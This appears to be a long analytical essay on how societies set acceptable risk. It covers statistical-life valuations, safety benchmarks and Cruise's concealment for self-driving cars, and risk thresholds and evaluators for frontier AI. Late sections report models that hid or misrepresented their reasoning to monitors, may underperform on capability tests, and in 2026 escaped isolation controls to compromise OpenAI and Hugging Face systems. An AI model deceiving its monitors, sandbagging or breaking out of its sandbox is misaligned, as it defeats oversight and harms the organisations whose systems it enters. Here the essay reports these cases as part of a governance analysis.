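| Risk aversion | Highest extinction risk the planner accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 45% |
| 1.5 (baseline) | 0.28% |
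| 2 | About 0.001% |

The reason is that wellbeing has a ceiling when the parameter is above 1. At 1.5, a person's wellbeing in a year is 2 × (1 − 1/√C), where C is consumption, and it stays below 2 however rich people become. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that C is about 47,000 today, which already gives 99.5% of the maximum. Growth of 30% can therefore add almost nothing to the wellbeing that extinction would eliminate.

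The 47,000 looks like a year's consumption in dollars, measured against a minimum of one dollar. The formula gives zero wellbeing at that minimum, the same as being dead, so the planner treats somebody living on two dollars a year as better off than dead and doing fairly well, although nobody can survive on that. If the minimum is $1,000 a year instead, C is 47 and the formula gives an acceptable risk of about 9%, more than thirty times as high.

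The value of a statistical life (VSL) offers a way to check which minimum is more sensible. A VSL of $10 million, spread over a typical person's remaining 40 years or so, is roughly $250,000 a year. With a minimum of one dollar, the planner would give up about $20 million to add one year to one person's life. With a minimum of $1,000, the planner would pay about $550,000, which is still high but much closer. The baseline is therefore far more cautious than the choices people make about their own lives.

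None of this makes 9% a reasonable risk to take. The figure is based on the assumptions that growth stays at 30% forever and benefits everyone, and that AI is either perfectly safe or immediately fatal. Growiec and Prettner warn that nobody knows whether people's attitudes to ordinary consumption are any guide to how much existential risk humanity should accept. They also find that if the risk kept rising with consumption, the planner would not accept it at all.

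### Where the price breaks down

The VSL is estimated from tiny risks and becomes less meaningful as risks grow. If people would pay $117 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, scaling up implies they would pay $117,000 to avoid a 1 in 100 risk, but many don't have that much. Only the very rich could pay $11.7 million to avoid certain death, and hardly anyone would accept $11.7 million to die. When a risk is small, the amount people would pay to avoid it may be fairly close to the amount they would accept to face it. When it is large, what they would pay is limited by their savings and what they would accept may have no limit, so there is no single exchange rate to use.

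Putting a price on everyone's life gives even stranger results. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a paper on AI systems that escape human control, prices human extinction in two ways. One follows the American judge Richard Posner in valuing each life at only $50,000, which leads to $600 trillion. The other adds up the world's wealth, at $487 trillion. A VSL of $10 million for about eight billion people would give $80,000 trillion, more than a hundred times either figure. The wealth method is also odd because money is worth nothing once nobody is left to spend it.

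A worker who takes a dangerous job at least gets extra pay, but a caller whom the ambulance system ranks too low gets no payment and never agreed to the risk. The VSL also averages what different people would pay. If half the population would pay $34 to avoid a risk and the other half would pay $200, the average is $117, and a company that uses that figure undervalues the risk to the second half. Even if everyone would have accepted the money, a company that never offered it can't claim that they agreed.

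A few people may decide for everyone whether to risk extinction. Growiec and Prettner expect that political leaders or the heads of AI companies will decide whether to deploy the most dangerous systems, and that these people may be unusually willing to gamble. In their table, a leader with a risk aversion of 1 would accept a 45% chance of killing everyone, while the baseline planner, given the same facts, would refuse anything over 0.28%. Even a leader who calculates correctly might have no right to make this choice.

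Wealth distorts the price because richer people can pay more to be safe. Chevalier notes that estimates of the VSL are about half as large in Europe as in the United States, roughly in line with incomes. A developer that used local figures would find it cheaper to try a risky system in a poorer country, although the people there have just as much to lose. American agencies prevent this at home by using one average for rich and poor. A single average protects poor people when somebody else pays for their safety, but it can hurt them when they pay for it themselves. If a rule adds $117 to every household's bills, a family that can't afford the rent might reasonably prefer to keep the money.

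Future generations can't take a dangerous job or answer a survey, so economists have to pick a value for their lives. Jones adds a future population as large as today's and values each life twice as much, because it would start from birth rather than from about age 40. The best amount to spend in his model then almost doubles, from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. Growiec and Prettner's planner gives later people less weight because it discounts the future at 3% a year. In their baseline, it would accept *certain* extinction in exchange for fast growth, provided that extinction came at least 196 years after AI took over, because everything after that date counts for only about 0.28% of the total. With no discount, the planner would not accept certain extinction at any date.

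## Comparing machines with people: self-driving cars

Many people dislike putting a price on safety. Lawmakers and developers of self-driving cars have mostly avoided doing so by comparing the cars with human drivers. If a self-driving car crashes less often than a human driver would, releasing it trades some lives for a larger number of lives, and governments can defend that standard publicly without mentioning money. But people who agree that a car should be "safer than a human driver" may disagree about which human drivers to compare it with, on which roads, how much safer it should be, and who may be hurt in the crashes that remain.

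### Which human driver

The average driver is the obvious benchmark for self-driving cars, but that average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Goodall's *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (2021) describes a car that crashes at the average rate as "somewhere between drunk and sober". The paper uses a study that put cameras and sensors in the cars of more than 3,500 Americans, so its data include minor crashes that were never reported to the police.

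| Drivers | Crashes per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| All | 2,020 |
| Sober | 2,010 |
| Attentive | 1,350 |
| Sober, rested, attentive and cautious ("model driver") | 1,347 |
| With a child in the back seat | 673 |

Leaving out drunk drivers hardly changes the crash rate, but leaving out inattentive ones cuts it by a third. A car 10% safer than average would have about 1,818 crashes over the same distance, 35% more than the model driver, so a careful person who switched to that car would be taking a greater risk.

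Before Britain legislated on self-driving cars, its Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, suggested three possible safety standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer than the average driver. Everyone who replied agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the rest.

Parliament chose a version of the first. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making the cars' safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers" and making British roads safer than they would be without the cars. The two aims can conflict. If everyone switched to cars 10% safer than the average driver, the roads would be safer, but by Goodall's figures the cars would still crash more often than careful drivers do.

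The draft principles in the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that closed in September, set the standard at "equivalent" rather than "higher" and require any comparison to use drivers "who are unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". The government admits that zero collisions would be unrealistic and explains that a stricter standard would delay cars that might save lives. It states this tradeoff openly and gives reasons, but doesn't put a number on it. Ministers rejected a target such as a fixed percentage reduction in collisions because Britain will have too few of these cars to show whether they meet it. Inspectors will instead judge behaviour, such as how well a car anticipates hazards. This is a reasonable way to test a car, but it gives pedestrians no estimate of the risk they face.

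American federal law protects the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, without comparing a self-driving car with any other driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can make a company fix a defect that creates such a risk, even in a car that meets every technical standard. When Goodall wrote in 2021, no state or federal rule banned automated vehicles for exceeding a set rate of crashes, injuries or deaths. One advantage of the American wording is that a company can be made to fix a particular fault even if its cars are safe on average. In December 2025 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, recalled its software because some of its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

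### What the crash figures show

Most of the evidence comes from Waymo. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by the company's researchers, covers 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over that distance, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

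In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, published an independent check, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Its researchers counted only crashes serious enough that the police would normally record them. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than the about 200 they would have had at the human rate in the same places.

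IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available, according to Carrier Management (2026). It counted 50 such crashes for Waymo's former rival Cruise but couldn't tell whether that was many or few. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, point out that the crash reports companies must send to NHTSA don't include miles driven. So outsiders can't use federal data alone to check a company's claim that its cars are safer than human drivers.

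The result also depends on which crashes one counts. The table compares the IIHS figures with Waymo's published figures for crashes with any reported injury.

| City | IIHS: crashes the police would record | Waymo: crashes with a reported injury |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |

San Francisco ranks worst of the three cities in one count and best in the other. The two counts also cover different periods, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the low IIHS figure may reflect inconsistent judgments about which crashes the police would record. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more crashes than human drivers have, though the sample was small.

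Deaths are the hardest to compare because they are so rare. By March 2026, according to EVwire, Waymo had driven more than 220 million miles and had 45 fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a 94% reduction. That implies about three such crashes, compared with 48 for human drivers. But about 1.13 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would have had only two or three deaths over that distance. By the 3/n rule of thumb, even a fleet with no deaths in 220 million miles could rule out only rates above about 1.4 per 100 million miles, which is higher than the average driver's rate.

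Researchers must also decide which deaths to count. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a car in Dallas struck a man in August and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Counting that death against Waymo seems unfair, but leaving it out would be unfair to human drivers unless researchers also left out crashes that the drivers were in but didn't cause.

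### Who is hurt in the crashes that remain

A self-driving fleet can be safer than human drivers overall but more dangerous to some people. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 30 people in cars and 10 on foot each year, and self-driving cars would kill 10 in cars and 16 on foot. Total deaths would fall from 40 to 26, but pedestrian deaths would rise by 60%. Pedestrians could reasonably object, as could the callers whose accents the ambulance system handled badly. The British draft says the cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", but doesn't explain what a proportionate increase would be.

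Waymo's fleet doesn't seem to shift risk in this way, since its figures show large reductions for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. People outside cars may expect to gain the most. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites an earlier finding that pedestrians and cyclists viewed self-driving cars more favourably than regular drivers did.

Driverless cars may also crash in unfamiliar ways. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) looks for these by comparing the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers. This method needs no mileage data, but it can't show whether driverless cars have more crashes of any type per mile. If human drivers have 100 crashes, 10 of them at left turns, and driverless cars have 30 over the same distance, 6 of them at left turns, the left-turn share is twice as high for driverless cars even though they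 have fewer left-turn crashes.

### Whether to wait for better cars

The best-known argument for early release is *The Enemy of Good* (2017) by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation. They modelled 500 possible futures, and in all of them releasing the cars early saved more lives in the long run. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these futures. In one, cars 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, improve to about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040 and save 580,000 lives by the same year.

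The difference of 520,000 lives comes mostly from the twenty-year delay. In the ambulance example, a year of testing could make up for the lives lost to delay because it made the system safer. In RAND's model, the cars improve mainly by driving, so keeping them off the road also slows their improvement. In effect, the people who die in the early crashes help train the cars that save others later.

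Neither of RAND's scenarios happened. Nobody sold a 10%-safer driverless car to the public in 2020. Waymo instead ran a small fleet in a few cities, and by January 2025 it had cut serious-injury crashes by 85%, close to the level that cars released early reach in 2035 in RAND's model. This is good evidence that developers can learn a great deal without selling immature cars to everyone. Going slowly still had a downside, because the fleet has prevented only about 45 serious crashes, while road deaths nationally exceeded 37,000 a year when RAND wrote.

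Kalra didn't recommend releasing the cars at 10% either. She thought a backlash against an early crash could halt the industry and lead to the greatest loss of life in the end, and that the right moment was probably somewhere in between. RAND disclosed that her husband ran a self-driving company, Nuro, and said he had no influence on the work.

### Why people ask for more than parity

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough*, surveyed 1,745 Americans to test how people would respond to RAND's 10%-safer car. They asked 873 of them how safe a self-driving taxi would have to be before they would ride in it, and asked the rest the same question about a taxi with a human driver. Only 11% of the first group would accept a self-driving taxi that was 10% safer than the average driver. Across both groups, the median respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear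 if everyone drove like them. People who rated their own driving more highly wanted a safer car.

Respondents couldn't rate themselves below average on that scale, so a second survey asked 896 people to rank their own safety. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of other drivers.

People's tendency to overrate their own driving doesn't fully explain why they demand more safety from self-driving cars than from human drivers. In a third study, 1,925 people gave the lowest safety ranking they would accept for a human driver or a self-driving car. On average, they required a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%. The researchers had told half of the participants that most people overrate their own driving. Those participants ranked themselves about 12 points lower and required less safety from a human driver, but their requirement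 for a self-driving car didn't measurably change.

Shariff and colleagues attribute the rest to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on software even when it performs as well as a person. They also discuss betrayal aversion, a special anger at harm from something meant to protect. In an earlier experiment, people preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of failing to one with a 1% chance of failing but a 0.01% chance of causing harm, though the second was safer overall. If developers promote self-driving cars as lifesavers, a death may provoke similar anger.

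The paper treats these demands as biases that could lead to more deaths by slowing adoption. Some of the demand is reasonable, though. Goodall's model driver would be less safe in a car 10% safer than average, and a parent with a child in the back seat would need a car about two thirds safer than average to be as safe as when driving themselves. The answers were also hypothetical, and people were asked whether they would ride in the cars, not whether they would accept them as pedestrians.

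A survey that Goodall reviews asked 504 people how safe a self-driving car should be before the authorities allow it on public streets. Most wanted one safer than at least 95% of drivers. Goodall sees a practical problem with this standard, because many drivers never crash in their lives and a car held to it might not be allowed to crash at all.

The British consultation offers developers some advice. A study by the consultancy DG Cities found that they could win much more support by promising cars safer than a careful human driver, and that describing the car's safety features worked better than emphasizing human error. Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) controlled, had done the reverse in July 2023, when it bought full-page newspaper advertisements with the headline "Humans are terrible drivers".

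### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The human driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before stopping. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and then steered the car towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

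Cruise emphasised that a human had caused the crash. The dragging was the new kind of harm, because most human drivers who had just hit someone would have got out to look. Cruise met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the day after the crash. A law firm Cruise hired to investigate, Quinn Emanuel, later found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. None of the employees at the meeting mentioned it. They meant to play the full video, according to Quinn Emanuel, but a poor internet connection probably kept the officials from seeing all of it. The DMV said it saw only the part up to the first stop and learned of the rest from another agency. Cruise showed journalists a clip that ended before the dragging, and its first written report to NHTSA left the dragging out.

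On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars weren't safe enough for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide two days later, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November.

In 2024, California's utilities commission penalized Cruise $112,500 and NHTSA penalized it $1.5 million. In November, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million, a tiny fraction of the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise. In December, GM stopped funding the robotaxi service, citing the time and money needed to expand in a competitive market.

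Cruise hid a crash, which is different from hiding a decision to accept crashes. But regulators had accepted some risk from driverless cars, and they needed honest crash reports to know whether the real risk was larger than that.

### Waymo says "when"

At the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in San Francisco in October 2025, an interviewer asked Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, whether society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi if robotaxis reduced traffic deaths, according to Slashdot's *Society Will Accept a Death Caused By a Robotaxi, Waymo Co-CEO Says*. "I think that society will," she answered. Futurism quotes her as adding that Waymo talks about "when" such a day will come, not "whether", and plans for it. The Independent's *Waymo co-CEO says society will accept a death* reports that she also said Waymo publishes its safety record and challenged its competitors to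 do the same.

Daily Dot reported that many people found the remark callous. In Witherite Law Group's *Fatalities Are Not Acceptable*, the injury lawyer Amy Witherite, whose firm makes its money from crash victims' claims, called it "deeply disturbing" that a business would present deaths as an acceptable cost of innovation. Mawakana had been asked to weigh deaths against deaths, but Witherite described the tradeoff as deaths against innovation, which turned the remark into a taboo tradeoff.

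Waymo kept operating despite the outcry, and by the spring of 2026 its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week. When one of them hit a child outside a school in Santa Monica in January, the company said that the car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to 6 and that the child reported minor injuries. Federal investigators opened a case. An ordinary driver might have braked later and hit the child harder, but a careful one might already have been driving more slowly past the school.

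These cases are weak evidence that concealment ruins companies and candour protects them. A Cruise car had badly injured a woman, while Mawakana was talking about a hypothetical death. Waymo also had a strong safety record with published mileage, and GM's stated reasons for leaving the business were commercial. The suspension of Cruise's permits is hard to attribute to hiding the dragging alone, because the DMV also objected to the cars. Two famous cases also leave out companies that hid something and got away with it.

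The Cruise case shows that a regulator can treat concealment as grounds for suspension in itself. Cruise's secret lasted about three weeks. The Waymo case shows that an executive can publicly predict a death and the company can keep operating. It is still unknown whether society will accept such a death, as she predicted. The Dallas crash didn't test her prediction, because another car hit the man first.

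Her statement was also much vaguer than it could have been. At 4 million miles a week, average American drivers would be involved in about 2.4 deaths a year. If Waymo's cars were involved in 80% fewer, that would be roughly one death every two years. The company could publish its own version of that estimate, show separately how many deaths it expects its cars to cause, and announce how many deaths would lead it to take the cars off the road.

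## Setting an acceptable level of risk for frontier AI models

A risk threshold is a stated probability and severity of harm beyond which a company or regulator will not allow an activity. Waymo would be publishing one if it announced how many deaths would lead it to take its cars off the road. Regulators of older industries routinely set such thresholds. American aviation authorities say that failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. If planes fly 100 million hours a year, that allows about one such failure every ten years. Britain's nuclear regulator calls a plant's risk of killing a member of the public "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

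Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, mostly publish capability thresholds in place of risk thresholds. A capability threshold is a stated ability of a model that triggers safeguards or a halt, such as helping a beginner make a known biological weapon. Readers can't tell from it how likely a disaster would have to be before the developer refused to go ahead.

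### Why developers measure abilities

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, gave the first full account of how the two kinds of threshold fit together. They point out that releasing a model means accepting some risk, even if the company never states how much. It might be accepting a 0.01% increase in the chance that somebody uses the model's instructions to acquire a biological weapon. At the time, companies didn't seem to have clear limits on the probability and severity of harm they would accept.

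Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are the right tool in theory, but that nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably enough to depend on the estimates. Aviation engineers can draw on records of millions of flights, but there are no such records for pandemics started with an AI model's help. It is easier to test what a model is able to do. Computing power used in training is easier still to measure, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. But computing power is a poor guide to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to decide which models need a closer look.

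They therefore recommend that companies choose a risk threshold, use it to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous without safeguards, and then make most decisions by testing for those capabilities. One reason to start with the risk threshold is that fixing a limit early makes it harder for a company to decide, once a model is ready to sell, that whatever risk remains is acceptable.

A strict limit also gives a company a reason to produce low risk estimates. Capability thresholds have a milder version of this problem, because a company can test a model half-heartedly, but outsiders with access can repeat the tests. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risks. They could define these by capabilities, risk estimates or other criteria, and most chose capabilities.

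The advantage of testing may be shrinking. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, describes advanced internal models that hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. A model that can tell it is being watched may also underperform on tests of dangerous abilities. Staying below a capability threshold is therefore less reassuring than it used to be. Risk thresholds aren't necessarily better, though, because risk estimates depend partly on the same tests.

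### The risk limit inside a capability threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, and describes a "High" and a "Critical" level of capability in each area. A model reaches High for biology if it gives "meaningful" help, compared with the tools available in 2021, to someone with basic training who wants to create a known threat. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

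"Meaningful" and "sufficiently" each conceal a number. Suppose that 20 people a year seriously try to make a biological weapon, that each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding without AI, and that a successful attack kills 5,000 people on average. Suppose also that a model over the High threshold raises each person's chance of success to 1%, and a model just under it to 0.3%.

| Model released | Attacks a year, on average | Added by the model | Added deaths a year |
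|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Over the threshold, no safeguards | 0.2 | 0.18 | 900 |
| Over the threshold, safeguards stop 90% of attackers | 0.038 | 0.018 | 90 |
| Over the threshold, safeguards stop 99% of attackers | 0.0218 | 0.0018 | 9 |
| Just under the threshold, no safeguards | 0.06 | 0.04 | 200 |

A company that considers 90% effective safeguards sufficient has accepted 90 expected deaths a year, and one that insists on 99% has accepted nine. Both could truthfully say that their safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. The weaker model adds more than twice as many deaths as the stronger one with 90% effective safeguards, because a rule that covers only High capability doesn't require safeguards for the weaker model.

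Koessler and colleagues would start from the acceptable risk and work back to the safeguards and the capability threshold. If society would accept at most 0.01 extra attacks a year, the stronger model's safeguards must stop at least 94% of attackers, since 0.18 × (1 − 0.944) is about 0.01. A model needs no safeguards only if it would add at most 0.01 attacks a year without them, which means raising each attacker's chance from 0.1% to no more than 0.15%. The capability threshold should therefore be far lower than the one in the example. A real company would have wide ranges instead of these invented figures, but it would know which estimates the decision depended on.

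OpenAI's choice of 2021 as the baseline is a good one. If the company compared each model with the one before, every model might add too little risk to cross the threshold.

The thresholds also depend on which harms count. The *Preparedness Framework* covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new laws, includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. The ambulance system's 30 deaths a year fall outside both definitions. Even after ten years, the total of 300 would be too small for the first, and no single incident would have killed enough people for the second. OpenAI explains that it set the bar high in the earlier document so that the worst risks get enough attention, and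 its other safety work covers smaller harms. That still leaves no published threshold for a harm that kills many people one at a time.

In the newer document, OpenAI writes that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over a model. It promises not to deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels. It never gives those levels as a probability, though it says that it leaves safety margins and has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. The company trusts its estimates enough to use them, so their unreliability can't be the whole reason it gives no number. If readers knew the limit, they could question whether it was the right one.

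### Who decides now

At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive picks, makes the final decision to release a model and accepts the remaining risk. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the company's leaders appoint its members and can decide without its recommendation. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. A few people in one company therefore make the first-order decision, while the risk falls on many people who have never used its products.

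European law also lets companies set the acceptable level of risk. For high-risk systems, the AI Act of 2024 requires enough safety measures that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The Act gives no number, and in practice the provider makes the judgment first. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that rank emergency calls, so the ambulance developer would have to decide whether 30 deaths were acceptable. According to The National Law Review, an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

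The largest general-purpose models come under different articles and a voluntary code of practice. Developers who follow the code define their own risk tiers and justify why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI keeps a longer document for this purpose, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* is its public summary.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, including the thresholds they use. California can therefore punish a developer for violating its framework, but not for setting lax thresholds.

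For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 specialists from government, business, universities and civil society to respond to 98 statements. The participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that conflicts of interest could affect the process. Most wanted companies to announce publicly when a model exceeds a threshold, but they didn't agree on what companies should do after that, or on how to justify a particular threshold.

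The survey has limits that Schuett and colleagues acknowledge. They never asked participants whether thresholds were a good idea, so their questions may have suggested that they were. They also ran a public consultation, but its participants chose to take part, so it can't show what most people think. Koessler and colleagues go further than the survey's participants by arguing that regulators are "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds. No survey could settle who has the right to decide. A legislature would have a much better claim than a company to impose a risk on people who never agreed to it, though no legislature represents everyone a pandemic could reach.

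### What the experts think the risk is

Knowing how large the risk is now would help anyone setting a limit. In 2026, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reported the judgments of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 10% or more if companies and governments carry on as they are. With cost-effective precautions, they still put the chance above 10% for five risks, including dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power, and above 5% for all 24.

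These figures are high partly because the definition of a catastrophe is broad, covering a million deaths, $100 billion of damage, or the collapse of democratic norms. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage and killed fewer than 2,000 people. At Jones's VSL of $10 million, a million deaths would be a hundred times worse than $100 billion of damage. Someone choosing a limit would need a separate estimate for each kind of catastrophe.

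MIT adds that most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. That depends on what the limit applies to. Ten per cent over five years is about 2% a year. If the catastrophe killed one million of the world's eight billion people at random, each person's yearly risk would be 2% of 1 in 8,000, or about 2.5 in a million. Britain's nuclear regulator would not forbid that, since its yearly limit for one person is 1 in 10,000. A limit on each person's risk can treat a million separate fatal accidents the same as one event that kills a million people. A useful risk threshold for frontier AI would also have to limit the chance of a single catastrophe.

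The experts gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for reducing the risks but judged users and the public the most exposed. MIT notes that the same is true of aviation and nuclear power, where binding standards and liability partly make up for the mismatch. Those mechanisms are weak or missing for AI.

### When a rival is less careful

OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share evidence that they are.

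Other companies have also said that their safeguards might depend on what competitors do. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote that it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little risk. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own safety protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Both companies have since revised these documents.

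This makes some sense, because if attackers can use a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards on one's own may stop very few attacks while hindering legitimate users. OpenAI also states its rule in advance and promises to announce when it uses it, which makes the clause far more open than a quiet decision to keep up with a competitor.

The weakness is that every company can use the same reasoning. Suppose three companies each stop 99% of attackers and a fourth stops only 60%. Under OpenAI's rule, each of the three could drop to 61% if it judged that this added little to the existing danger. If the fourth company later improved its safeguards or went out of business, the other three would be the main source of danger. OpenAI's clause does not require restoring the safeguards when the reason for lowering them disappears, and adding that requirement would be a small burden on the company.

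### Methods, results, estimates and decisions

Developers say they withhold information mainly because publishing it could help people misuse a model, help thieves steal it, or give competitors a trade secret. In its framework, OpenAI promises public reports on major releases but allows itself to redact or summarise them where necessary, "such as to protect intellectual property or safety". California's law is stricter. A developer that redacts a required document must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and must keep the full version for five years. This is the second-order publicity described earlier, which means being open about the rule for keeping secrets.

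The case for secrecy is strongest for methods, such as the wording that gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen. Test questions also need protection, because a developer could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, which would make the test useless. But outsiders can't tell how much a result means without knowing how hard the testers tried. An independent evaluator who has seen the methods can vouch for them without publishing them.

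*Test results* are different because an attacker who hears that a model has crossed a threshold learns that it is worth stealing or tricking, but not how to do it. Companies can disclose this, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it announced that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. This means that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. Customers and the people defending those systems needed to know. But a list of the systems that Astra broke into most easily would help attackers, at least until somebody had fixed the flaws.

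Publishing a *risk estimate* seldom helps an attacker, for the reasons given earlier. The estimate also has little value as a trade secret, since a competitor can't build anything from a figure such as 0.018 added attacks a year. Companies mainly have to fear embarrassment and lawsuits. Viscusi's mock jurors punished companies more for writing down a price for lives, and a developer's lawyers would expect jurors to react the same way to a written probability of mass death. These fears explain why companies don't publish their estimates, but they don't justify it, because the people at risk are the ones who would learn something from them.

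There is even less reason to hide the *decision*. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning when it releases a major model, but the framework doesn't require it to say whether its advisory group recommended the release. Like jurors, the group's members might speak less frankly if every remark became public. The company could avoid that by publishing only the recommendation, the final decision and the reason for any difference between them. Employees can already ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation on capabilities, within limits for very sensitive information. If thousands of employees may read that summary, the company could presumably publish much of it.

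### Evaluators on the inside

Anthropic and OpenAI now let outsiders check some of what they withhold. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had received access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

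The expectations OpenAI set out for safety assessors in September include giving the company time to fix what they find before they publish it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers usually give software companies the same time, which makes sense for a weakness that attackers could use. It makes much less sense if assessors find that a company misdescribed a test or ignored its own threshold, because a delay would then mainly protect the company.

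Embedded evaluators have a better view and more independence than the kidney network's committee of insiders. But the companies still choose the evaluators and agree with them on what they will examine. More importantly, an evaluator checks whether a model has crossed a threshold the company set. If the company has decided to accept 90 expected deaths a year, the evaluator can confirm that the figure is 90 and not 900, but has no authority to decide whether 90 is too many.

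### Late 2026: what came out, and through whom

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced. Without being told to, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

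OpenAI slowed its model development on 18 August because of the breakout and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI also began rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* and added monitoring that uses about 20% extra computing power.

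The framework required OpenAI to halt development of any model that reached Critical until the company had specified adequate safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared that Astra had reached Critical and described stronger safeguards. OpenAI had launched the model by 11 September, and *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) lists it among that season's releases.

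The threshold led OpenAI to pause a valuable training run and use a lot of computing power on monitoring. But OpenAI set the threshold itself, and then within a few weeks it ran the tests, wrote the standard for letting the model past the threshold and judged that the model met that standard. Even a sincere company could be too lenient with itself in this position. Someone has to write the standard the first time a model reaches a new level, but OpenAI could have been required to get an outside body to approve it.

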